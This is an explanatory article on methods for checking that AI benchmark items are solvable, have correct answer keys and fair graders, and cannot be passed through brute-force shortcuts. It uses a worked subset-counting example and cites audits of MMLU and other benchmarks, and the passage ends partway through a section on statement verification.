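# Automated checks that benchmark problems are solvable and cannot be passed by brute force

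## What a correct answer is meant to show, and how an item can mislead

A benchmark is a set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do and to compare them. Most current benchmarks are for large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and carry out longer tasks on a computer. A score is informative about a model only if the problems are sound, so careful builders test the problems before they test any model. They check whether anyone could reach the expected answer, and whether it can be reached without the skill the problem is meant to measure, most obviously by brute-force search.

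Benchmark scores can affect both the course of AI research and how models are regulated. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links two turning points in the field to benchmarks. In a 1987 speech-to-text test from DARPA, the US defence research agency, the best AI did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin. Regulators have since begun using benchmarks too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect them to be fundamental to how the EU's AI Act identifies general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A model whose score understates its abilities could escape that classification.

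### What an item consists of

An item is one problem or task in a benchmark. It has a statement, which the model sees, and a reference answer (also called the answer key), which is the final answer that counts as correct. A grader, which can be a program, model or person, decides whether a submitted answer counts as correct. The item normally also has a reference solution, which is the author's full working from the statement to the answer.

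*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual scoring scheme as follows. An item is a pair (q, a*), a problem and its reference answer. The model produces a solution s, which ends in a final answer â(s). The score is 1 if â(s) is equivalent to a* and 0 otherwise. This rule uses neither the reference solution nor any of the model's working before the final answer.

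The main reason for grading this way is cost. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built one benchmark of 400 olympiad problems with short answers and another of 60 problems that call for full proofs. For the first, they picked problems whose answers a grader could check quickly and reliably, and they reworked some proof problems to give them short answers. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 791 of 800. Eight of the nine disagreements were right answers that it marked wrong. They also built an automatic grader for the proofs but did not trust it enough for their main results, so they paid for expert marking, which few benchmark builders can afford for every new model.

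Luong and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a correct short answer through flawed reasoning, and that guessing an answer is often much easier than deriving it. In their 2025 results, Grok 4 scored 73.1% on the short-answer set, 46.7% on the easier half of the proof set and 18.6% on the harder half. The drop does not measure how much Grok 4 guessed, because the sets contain different problems and writing a proof is a separate skill. It does show that a good short-answer score is weak evidence of how well a model will do on proofs.

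### Construct, task and outcome validity

Treating a score as evidence of reasoning assumes, as Ren and colleagues point out, that correct answers came from using the ability the item is meant to assess. Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier with intelligence and extroversion, which are constructs, meaning quantities that can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of an online puzzle site that tells players they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. Finishing a sudoku quickly is evidence of some ability, but it probably doesn't show that the player is smarter than those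 executives.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A team of 29 experts coded each paper for what it set out to measure, the tasks and metric it used, and the claims it based on the results. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Exact matching against a reference answer was by far the most common metric. It was used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else.

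The percentages are approximate. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sample also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A more relevant limitation here is that the reviewers judged papers rather than individual problems. A benchmark could meet every criterion in their codebook and still have a wrong answer key for one item in ten, because finding a wrong key requires working the problem.

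Two narrower terms are more useful for describing faults in individual items. Both come from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for tasks that models carry out over many steps, but they also apply to ordinary questions. An item has task validity when solvers can solve it if and only if they have the ability under test. It has outcome validity when the grader's verdict correctly indicates whether the solver succeeded. A score is a reliable measure of the ability only if the items have both.

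Construct validity requires both links, but they are not sufficient. Bean and colleagues note that the AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on its problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Even if every item were flawless, the benchmark would still be a poor guide to calculation in general.

Checking that several benchmarks of the same ability rank models alike is a standard test of construct validity, called convergent validity, but it is a weak way to catch the faults that matter here because it doesn't inspect the items themselves. If three mathematics benchmarks all reward numerical search, a model that searches well will do well on all three, and the agreement between them will look like confirmation that they measure mathematical ability.

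### False passes and false fails

An item can mislead through a false pass, in which work is marked correct but doesn't show the tested ability, or a false fail, in which correct work is marked wrong. The older terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing because writers disagree about what counts as positive. Zhu and colleagues use "false positive" for an undeserved success, while *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which agents write database code, uses it for a correct output that the grader flagged as a mismatch.

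| Fault in the item | Condition it breaks | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| The statement leaves out or contradicts something the solver needs | Task validity | False fail |
| Search, guessing or a stray cue leads to the answer | Task validity | False pass |
| The reference answer is wrong | Outcome validity | False fail, or a false pass for work that repeats the author's mistake |
| The grader rejects an equivalent form of the answer | Outcome validity | False fail |
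| The grader accepts wrong or unfinished work | Outcome validity | False pass |

The first row does not quite fit the definition, because when a problem statement contradicts itself, there may be no correct work for the grader to reject. A solver with the ability still loses the mark.

Eriksson and colleagues describe a much-cited false pass from medicine, in which an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy was actually detecting chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and the tubes were visible in most of the positive training images. When researchers excluded images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. A shortcut like this one is any way to get a correct score without using the tested ability. Brute force, which means trying candidates until one fits, is a shortcut only when it replaces that ability. Ren and colleagues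 give the example of a quadratic equation, which a model can solve with the formula or by trying numbers until two work. Checking only the roots does not show which method the model used. By Ren and colleagues' count, between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' credited answers relied on some kind of shortcut, depending on the model.

False fails can be just as common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined results on several physics benchmarks. Across three sets from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 audited cases to errors in the benchmark or its grader, and four to the model. The grader was usually at fault on the two sets with rule-based graders, and the item was usually at fault on the third. After the auditors dropped flawed questions and repaired the grading, the average score over four attempts rose by a mean of 46.0 percentage points across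 nine benchmark-model pairs. Part of that rise comes from the dropped questions, so it is not a direct measure of false fails. The auditors also had labels only for explaining failures, so their tally would not have included items a model passed by luck.

### Why a plausible score proves nothing about the items

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and 10% of the keys are wrong. A model can properly solve 40% of the items. On the rest it has no proper solution, but shortcuts lead it to the true answer on 20% of them. Assume also that the wrong keys are spread evenly and that the model never hits a wrong key by accident. Then the model reaches the true answer on 52 items, and the grader gives credit for nine-tenths of those:

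0.9 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.468

The score is 46.8%. It is meant to measure the share of items properly solved, which is 40%. In every 100 items, wrong keys turn 4 properly solved items into false fails and shortcuts add 10.8 false passes, which gives 40 − 4 + 10.8 = 46.8. Without shortcuts, the score would be 0.9 × 0.40, or 36%. Neither score is far enough from 40% to arouse suspicion.

So the two errors partly cancel, and they could cancel completely. If shortcuts worked on about 7.4% of the remaining items instead of 20%, there would be 4 false fails and 4 false passes, and the score would be exactly 40%, which is correct even though a tenth of the keys are wrong. The errors would not cancel for stronger or weaker models. On the same items and with the same 7.4%, a model that can solve 80% would score about 73%, because wrong keys lower a score more when the model has more correct answers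 to be marked wrong. A model that can solve 10% would score 15%, because shortcuts help weak models most.

Rankings can also be wrong. With the 20% shortcut rate from earlier, a second model that properly solves half the items and takes no shortcuts scores 45%. That is below the first model's 46.8%, even though the second model is clearly better.

Repairing only one kind of fault can make a score less accurate. If the builder corrects all the answer keys but leaves the shortcuts, the first model's score rises from 46.8% to 52%, further from the truth. A 10% fault rate is also not a pessimistic assumption. Experts wrote and vetted the research-level mathematics problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, but its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

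### An example item, and the order of the checks

Here is an item small enough to follow through every check:

How many subsets of {1, ..., 20} contain no two consecutive numbers?

The reference answer is 17,711, which includes the empty set. The grader compares two whole numbers. A solver can reach the answer in at least three ways. It can derive a recurrence, a rule that gives the count for a larger set from the counts for smaller ones. It can enumerate all the subsets with a program and count those that qualify. Or it can count by hand for a few small sets, spot a pattern and extrapolate to 20.

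To judge what a correct answer to a benchmark item shows, a builder first checks that the item is solvable. In the solution-given test, a model receives the problem and its reference solution and must produce an answer that the grader accepts. If the model fails, the reference answer or the problem statement may be at fault, so the builder audits both. The builder then checks that the form of the answer makes it hard to guess and that the grader accepts every equivalent way of writing it.

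It only makes sense to look for shortcuts after that. A quick first check is the length of the reference solution. Then a code agent, a language model that can write and run programs over many steps, makes a serious attempt to solve the problem by brute force. Tasks that a model carries out in a software environment need two further checks. One is a reference run, in which the author's own solution goes through the environment and the grader. The other is a search for ways to pass without doing the work. Once models have taken the benchmark, someone has to read the solutions that scored as correct.

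Builders order the checks differently for different subjects. *AlgoBench* (2026) describes a programming benchmark made by altering existing problems and screening each candidate in four steps. The builders first run the old problem's solution on the new problem and reject the candidate if that solution still works. They then write a new reference solution and a brute-force oracle, a program that finds the answers by exhaustive search. Next, they discard near-paraphrases of the original. Finally, they verify that the new solution runs within the intended time and memory.

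A builder has reason to check solvability before brute-force resistance, because a wrong answer key can make an item look resistant. If the key to the subset item were mistakenly 17,710, a code agent would enumerate the subsets, return the correct answer of 17,711 and be marked wrong. The builder would then record the item as resistant to brute force.

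## Testing whether an item can be solved when the solution is supplied

The solution-given test can catch a wrong key like 17,710 before anyone seriously attempts the problem. Following a solution is much easier than finding one, so if a capable model has the author's solution and still can't produce an answer that the grader accepts, the item is probably faulty.

The test has four versions. From most help to least, the builder can submit the reference answer, run the complete reference solution, give a model the solution without its final answer, or give a model only the method. With less help, a pass is better evidence that the item is sound, because the solver has worked out more of the answer from the problem statement. A failure is harder to interpret, because the solver may just have got stuck. It makes sense to start with the most help and repair any item that fails before moving to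 the next version.

### Submitting the reference answer to the grader

The first version of this check needs no solver. The builder submits the reference answer as though a solver had produced it and checks that the grader accepts it. This can fail if the grader misreads the answer. For example, a grader that stops reading a number at the comma would read 17,711 as 17 and reject the reference answer.

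*AlgoWorlds* (2026) describes a benchmark of optimisation problems. Before testing any model, the builders checked that the grader accepted each problem's best decision, which a separate algorithm had verified, and reproduced its value. They also checked that the grader accepted a feasible but inferior decision, which they used to set the scoring scale. All 240 problems passed both checks.

Models rarely reply with only the answer, so submitting the answer key alone is an easy test for a grader. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), people inspected an agent's output on 153 data-analysis tasks and found 72 answers that matched the correct one. A strict grader with a rule-of-thumb parser recognised only 26% of those matches. A better parser raised that to 86%, and a more lenient grader reached 97%. Benchmark builders should therefore also submit the key inside the sort of reply a model would write.

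A grader that accepts everything would also pass this check, so the check needs some wrong answers too. For the subset item, 17,710 and an empty reply would be a reasonable start. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a language model used as a grader, with constructed answers that were correct, incorrect or empty. The grader made three mistakes, all on empty answers (two out of 30 for AIME problems and one out of 30 for problems from the MATH dataset), so a test that used only wrong numbers would have missed them.

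This version can't reveal a wrong key. If the key is 17,710, submitting 17,710 succeeds.

### Running the reference solution

The second version, the reference run, runs the author's solution under the same time and resource limits that a model will face. It matters most for agent tasks, where a missing file or a short time limit can make a task impossible for any solver. For the subset item, this means running the author's program and checking whether the grader accepts its output.

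Some builders require a successful run before they include a problem. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) reports that the builders of PhysClosureBench, a set of physics research tasks based on published studies, admitted a task only after they had reproduced the expected physical behaviour inside the benchmark's own setting. *CP-SynC* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a benchmark of constraint problems, such as puzzles and industrial planning. The reference formulation had to solve each supplied instance within 30 seconds and, where the problem asked for the best solution, find an optimal one.

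*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives the most detailed practical advice on this check, drawing on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work at a computer's command line. Bercovich counts a task as solvable if someone who knows exactly what to do could finish it within the time and resource limits. The grader should also run hundreds of times without crashing or timing out. Whenever a builder changes a task to block cheating, they must rerun the reference solution, because the change may have made the task impossible to solve honestly.

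A reference solution can run successfully and still have a serious flaw, because it may use knowledge that the solver doesn't have. Bercovich's example is an encryption task whose reference solution already contains the key. The solution runs and the grader accepts it, but this doesn't show that anyone could find the key from the task's files. In a task about diagnosing a broken system, a fair reference solution would run commands to find the fault before fixing it. If it goes straight to the repair, the author may have written it from knowledge of a fault they planted. Bercovich often sees this problem in synthetic tasks, where the author scrambles some data and the agent has to recover it. It is also common when an author builds a solution with an AI and then deletes part of it to make a task, with no evidence that a solver could reconstruct the missing part.

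Running the solution can't reveal this. Someone has to read it and check where the solver could have learned the information each step uses. Bercovich also asks the task author for a complete path from the instructions to the accepted answer, in the detail their field expects. The guide is based on experience and doesn't count how many faulty tasks each check caught, but the encryption example shows that a successful reference run doesn't prove a task is solvable.

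A reference run is also circular when the reference solution generated the expected answers. This is often the case in programming benchmarks, where the author's program produces the expected output for each test input and therefore passes. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing two programs. A language model writes a new problem, an efficient solution and a simple brute-force solution, and the system accepts the problem only if the two solutions agree on every test. About 94% of the problems that passed this automatic check were correct. Because one model wrote the problem statement and both programs, the check would miss a misunderstanding shared by all three.

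The same system also tests its graders with deliberately damaged solutions. For interactive problems, where the grader exchanges messages with the submitted program, a model makes small logical changes to the reference solution, such as an off-by-one error or a missing check, and then writes three candidate graders. The system prefers graders that accept the original solution and, among those, picks the one that rejects the most damaged copies. The damaged copies serve the same purpose as the wrong answers in the first check.

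### Giving a model the solution without its final answer

Here is a reference solution to the subset item. Let a(n) be the number of qualifying subsets of {1, ..., n}. A qualifying subset either leaves out n, which gives a(n − 1) possibilities, or contains n and therefore leaves out n − 1, which gives a(n − 2). So

a(n) = a(n − 1) + a(n − 2), with a(0) = 1 and a(1) = 2,

and a(20) = 17,711.

For the third version, the builder deletes the last line of the solution and gives the rest to a model along with the problem. The model then has to carry out 19 additions. If it returns 17,711 and the grader rejects it, the disagreement between the solution and the key exposes the mistaken key of 17,710. If the author's last line had stayed in and read "a(20) = 17,710", the model could have copied it and passed.

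Copying is a risk, at least with small models. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct working that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate fell to 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and to about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Garcia tested nothing larger, and current frontier models may hardly ever make this mistake, but deleting the line that states the answer takes almost no effort.

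Removing the answer from a solution takes some care. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used solutions without answers to forecast the scores of large models from those of small ones. For problems from the AIME and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, they sampled solutions from a frontier model and kept those that reached the right answer. A model then rewrote each one to stop before the final step. A search of the rewritten solutions found the answer in 19 of 600 for the AIME and 158 of 1,760 for Humanity's Last Exam. Only six of those 177 gave the answer away. In the rest, the same characters appeared for another reason, such as being an intermediate value. An automatic search is therefore useful for finding possible leaks, but someone has to read them. It will also miss some leaks, such as a subset solution that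 ends in "10,946 + 6,765" and leaves only the addition to reach the answer, 17,711.

Published solve rates with the solution supplied come mainly from research with other aims. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied whether models can predict their own successes. For 1,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, they replaced the final answer in the worked solution with a marker. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 97% across models, apparently with the solution supplied, and no frontier model exceeded 91% without it. A benchmark builder could use the failures to find problems to inspect by hand. If the best model failed on 3% of the 1,000 problems even with the solution, there would be about 30 to inspect. Moran and Whiting weren't auditing the problems, so their rates don't show how many failures came from bad items.

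Many of these failures could have come from the solvers. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested a family of small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Even when given the whole solution except the answer, the models trained with less than 10²² operations scored at most 12%. It is very unlikely that 88% of these problems are broken, so the models must have been too weak to use the help. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found something similar with partial solutions. They took mathematics problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that all the tested models found this hard. These were open-weight models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may use partial solutions better.

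A builder should therefore use the strongest solver available and first test it on items known to be sound, with their solutions supplied. If it can't follow those solutions reliably, its failures on new items are weak evidence that those items are flawed.

### Giving only the method or a hint

In the fourth version, the model gets a hint and solves the rest itself. For the subset item, the hint might be "consider whether the largest number is in the subset". Bercovich recommends a version of this for agent tasks, temporarily over-specifying the instruction by naming the method or adding hints, then checking whether the agent can pass. If it can, the hard part was choosing the approach, and the grader is fair to anyone who uses that method. If it can't, Bercovich advises examining the grader more closely.

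This test catches graders that accept only work resembling the author's solution, which a reference run can't do. The fault arises because an author often writes the grader and the solution together. For instance, the grader might check for a particular software library when the task asked only for a result. The author's own solution always passes such a grader, but a model that knows the method and writes its own solution may fail. A pass covers only the method in the hint, so the grader might still reject a correct solution that uses another method.

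Failures in this version are weak evidence that an item is broken, because hints often don't help much. When van Adrichem and colleagues revealed a solution gradually from the beginning, accuracy changed little until most of the solution was visible. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that good step-by-step plans raised three recent models' scores on a set of mathematics problems by between 0 and 6.7 percentage points. The gains were larger on one set of tool-use tasks, at up to 16.8 points. If a model fails a hard mathematics item even with a hint, the problem may well be fair but too difficult for the model, so the builder should test again with the full solution before blaming the grader.

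Hints can also settle arguments about whether a task statement is complete. Reviewers of specialised tasks often complain that a detail is missing, and task authors reply that it is standard in their field. Bercovich suggests adding the disputed detail and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, the difficulty lay in one fact that the solver didn't know, and the task is weak whether or not that detail is standard.

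### Reading the rates together

A benchmark builder can combine three measurements: whether the grader accepts the answer key, how often a model reaches that answer when given the solution with the final answer removed, and how often the same model reaches it without the solution.

| Grader accepts the key | Solve rate with solution | Solve rate without | Likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
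| No | Any | Any | The grader or the format of the key is broken | Repair it and start again |
| Yes | High | Low | A sound, hard item, or a statement that leaves out something the solution supplies | Check that every fact in the solution follows from the statement |
| Yes | High | High | A sound item that is easy for this model, or one with a shortcut | Decide whether it is too easy; look for shortcuts |
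| Yes | Low | Low | A broken solution, statement, key or grader, or a solver too weak to follow | Try a stronger solver, then audit the item |
| Yes | Low | High | A wrong or confusing solution attached to a key that is probably right | Rework the solution |

The second row is the result a builder hopes for, but it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose the subset item's author meant the numbers to be arranged in a circle, so that 20 and 1 count as consecutive, but forgot to say so. The correct count for a circle is 15,127. The reference solution mentions the circle, so a model that reads it reaches 15,127 and passes. A model that sees only the statement answers 17,711, which is correct for the problem as written, and fails every time. These pass rates are the same as those of a sound, hard item. Adding "in a circle" to the statement would remove most of the difficulty, which is the pattern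 Bercovich warns about.

Measuring the rates also requires more than one attempt per item. With one attempt each, a solver that follows a sound solution correctly 90% of the time would fail on about 50 out of 500 sound items, and someone would have to inspect all of them only to find no fault. If the builder flags an item only after three failures in a row, the expected number of sound items flagged falls to 500 × 0.1³, or 0.5, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice, a model that misreads a solution once is likely to misread it again, so the true number would be higher, though still well below 50.

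### When the model follows the solution without checking it

The main weakness of the third version is that a model can pass without understanding anything, by doing the solution's arithmetic and never checking whether the solution is right. The builder can control for this by planting an error. In the subset solution, the builder changes a(1) = 2 to a(1) = 1, which amounts to forgetting that the set {1} has two qualifying subsets, itself and the empty set. The recurrence is unchanged, but it now gives a(20) = 10,946. A model that returns 10,946 is following the solution without checking it.

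If a model returns 17,711, the control doesn't show how it got there. The model may have noticed the bad starting value, or it may have ignored the solution and solved the problem alone, which any strong model could do with an item this easy. Garcia's rule for experiments with corrupted reasoning is to compare the score with the reasoning supplied against the score on the question alone, and to draw conclusions only if there is a clear gap. For the control, this means planting errors mainly in items that the model rarely solves by itself. On those items, a correct answer after a corrupted solution probably means that the model found and repaired the error.

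The planted error has to change the final answer, and the builder should work out the resulting wrong answer in advance, as with 10,946. Otherwise, a model that followed the planted error looks the same as one that made its own mistake. The error should also be plausible. Wang and colleagues had one model write misleading plans and another check that the plans were plausible, were relevant to the task and did not contain the answer. It may also help to put the error after a correct beginning. In one of their conditions, the plan began correctly and then became misleading, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 43.3% on the mathematics problems, compared with 80.0% when the plan stopped after the correct part.

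Their results suggest that even recent models often follow a misleading plan. When the plan was misleading from the start, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 76.7% to 33.3% and GLM 5.2 from 80.0% to 40.0%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash fell only from 76.7% to 66.7%. The scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests a set of about 30 problems, so small differences mean little. The plans were also lists of goals, whereas a reference solution contains the actual working, and a model might treat the two differently. Still, the spread between models is a good reason to run the control on whichever solver the builder intends to use.

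Models may also be worse at checking solutions to problems they can't solve themselves, which are the items where checking matters most. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested how often models found the first wrong step in a solution. On the MATH dataset, GPT-5 found it in 70.5% of cases where it had solved the problem and 24.6% where it hadn't. For GPT-4, the figures were 61.5% and 23.0%. Newer models will do better on these problems because they can solve more of them. But they are likely to remain worse at checking items in a hard benchmark, because its builder deliberately collects items that current models can't solve.

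A follower, meaning a model that does whatever the solution says, is still useful for part of this check, as the subset item shows. The middle column below is for a follower, and the right-hand column is for a model that always works out the true answer.

| State of the item | A model that follows the solution | A model that finds the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solution and key both right | Returns 17,711 and passes | Returns 17,711 and passes |
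| Solution right, key 17,710 | Returns 17,711 and fails: fault exposed | Returns 17,711 and fails: fault exposed |
| Solution gives 10,946, key right | Returns 10,946 and fails: fault exposed | Returns 17,711 and passes: fault hidden |
| Solution and key both give 10,946 | Returns 10,946 and passes: fault hidden | Returns 17,711 and fails: fault exposed |

The last row is the dangerous one because authors normally get the key from their own solution, so a mistake in the solution usually ends up in the key as well. If the solver follows the supplied solution, the test then shows only that the solution and key agree, not that either is correct. To catch a shared mistake, a person or a model has to solve the problem without seeing the solution.

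Replacing the grader doesn't help if the new one relies on the same incorrect solution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' physics answers with a correct solution, a deliberately false one or none. Their marking errors were larger with the false solution than with none. In a cluster of cases, they gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from the false solution.

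A solver that doesn't follow the supplied solution can also hide faults, by silently repairing them. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes pairs of twin problems, one consistent and the other flawed. On several flawed problems from one family, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 ignored one piece of the given data and solved what remained. If a problem's author had silently made the same repair while writing the answer key, the grader would accept this answer, and a contradictory problem would pass the test. It helps to ask the solver to list anything it had to assume, correct or ignore, and to read that list even when the answer is right.

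### Asking a model to judge the solution

A model can also inspect the solution directly. *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to turn existing mathematics problems into harder ones with solutions, and a second agent to check that the new problems are solvable. The second agent first looks for obvious errors in the problem statement, then checks the proposed solution step by step against a list of known types of reasoning error. If every step holds, there is at least one route to the answer, so the problem is solvable. If the solution has a flaw, the system discards the problem, even though the problem itself might be fine.

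Unlike the solution-given test, having an agent check each step of a solution works for proof problems, which have no short answer to compare. It can also, in principle, catch a mistake shared by the solution and the answer key, because the agent checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. In practice, it depends on the skill that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked on problems they couldn't solve.

Guo and colleagues tested the solvability agent by giving the problems it had accepted to an outside judge, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning. They ran the whole system with five models.

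| Model running the system | Problems accepted by its solvability agent | Confirmed by the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 98 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94 | 83 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 97 | 83 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 90 | 74 |

Overall, the judge confirmed 432 of 477, or about 91%. This figure measures agreement between models, and two models can accept the same bad step. The rate also varied between models, which matters to anyone who copies the method. With Kimi-K2-Thinking, the judge disputed nearly one accepted problem in five, even though that model's solvability agent had rejected an average of 5.71 candidates for every problem the system accepted, compared with 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro.

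A co-author who was a postgraduate student in mathematics also examined 127 problems that the judge had called valid, and agreed on 126. This is good evidence that the judge seldom approves a broken problem, at least at this level of difficulty. But the sample contained only problems that both models had accepted, so it can't show whether the judge was right about the 45 it disputed, or how many sound problems the solvability agents discarded.

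## Finding wrong answer keys and faulty problem statements

A builder needs evidence that doesn't come from the author to catch a mistake shared by the reference solution and the answer key. Models can solve the problem without seeing the key, or check the problem statement by itself. A simple but slow program can compute the answer. If many models have already taken the benchmark, the pattern of their right and wrong answers can also point to faulty problems.

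### Solving the problem without the key

The builder gives several strong models only the problem statement, lets each make several attempts, and compares the answers they settle on. If the models agree with each other but not with the key, a reviewer checks the item. If the key for the subset item were mistakenly 17,710, every strong model would return 17,711, and the reviewer could find the error in minutes.

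Requiring the models to agree limits how many questions need review. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that models with similar accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks disagreed with each other on 16% to 66% of the questions. A builder who reviewed every disagreement might have to review most of the benchmark.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects that students compiled from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes errors ranging from copying mistakes, such as a key of C where the source gives B, to questions with missing context. Some errors are easy to see, such as one in a question described in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026). The question asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth, and the key is the destruction of the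 ozone layer, although another option is a sudden fall in the supply of animals for food.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. Experts settled 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from the models. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new.

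Unanimous disagreement with the key was therefore very good evidence of a wrong key, but it missed most of the wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, so the check would have missed the other 51 (60%). It misses a wrong key whenever even one model picks that key, whether by mistake, by luck or because the published key was in its training data.

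A builder can loosen the rule to catch more wrong keys, but this also raises more false alarms. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions that 12 models had answered. On 94 of the questions that all 12 got wrong, at least eight had given the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each objection. The reviewer upheld the objection on 59 of the 94 questions (63%). On the other 35, at least eight models had apparently made the same mistake. These figures are provisional because the flagged questions then went to clinicians for review.

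Two features of that audit are worth copying. It mixed in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, so a question's inclusion did not by itself mean that its key was suspect. It also had a reviewer defend the key, which removed 11 weak objections out of 136. However, the auditor could see the key while choosing its own answer, which may have biased it towards the key.

The audit also covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other. Objections to 60 of these questions survived, but only four were about plainly wrong keys and 39 were about ambiguous or flawed questions. Disagreement among strong models seems to be a better sign of an unclear question than of a wrong key.

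### How much agreement between models proves

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is stronger evidence of a wrong key if they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 of them with wrong keys, and the models vote unanimously against 40 of those 100 keys. If the models also share a wrong answer on one in 1,000 of the 900 sound items, there is about one false alarm, and 40 of the 41 flagged items have wrong keys. If they share a wrong answer on 5% of the sound items, there are 45 false alarms, and fewer than half of the flagged items have wrong keys.

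MMLU is like the first case because current models find it easy. A hard benchmark is more like the second, because models fail many of its sound items, possibly in the same way. A builder therefore can't assume that the MMLU result, 63 wrong keys in 69 disputes, holds for research-level problems.

An item that every model fails is still worth checking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about images, each with answers from ten people. At most three of the ten people had given the official answer on 13% of all the questions, and on 53% of the questions that every model failed. In one case the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people had given, while the models offered answers such as "examining specimen". Doubtful answers like this were about four times as common among the questions that every model failed as in the whole set, though nearly half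 of the failed questions did not have one. A benchmark that keeps only the items models fail therefore tends to collect broken ones.

### Checking the problem statement

Models that solve an item independently may quietly repair a contradiction in the statement and carry on, so it helps to check the statement directly. Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, describe a system called MathQ-Verify, which they built to clean mathematics problems for training models. It has five stages:

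1. Check that the text is a real mathematics question, with no stray instructions such as "please rewrite" and no leaked answer.
2. Look for errors in spelling, grammar and the formatting of formulas.
3. Split the question into its separate conditions and check each against mathematical definitions. A square plot of land with an area of −325 square metres fails here.
4. Look for contradictions between conditions that are each acceptable alone.
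5. Check that the conditions are enough to determine what the question asks for.

A question has to pass all five. The subset question does, because its conditions are consistent and determine a single count. It would also pass if the author had forgotten to mention the circle, because the statement would still be complete and consistent. Independent solving would catch this omission, because the models would return 17,711 and the answer key would be 15,127.

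Missing conditions can be hard to spot when they are matters of convention. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question from Humanity's Last Exam about how many times a material can bear a load before it fails. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard and gives a different answer. In the same study, a close review of 99 questions found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

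Shen and colleagues tested MathQ-Verify on 2,147 synthetic problems that people had checked, of which 848 were faulty. Contradictions were the most common fault, with 300 cases. They also tried requiring several models to approve a question before the system accepted it. The counts below are calculated from their results.

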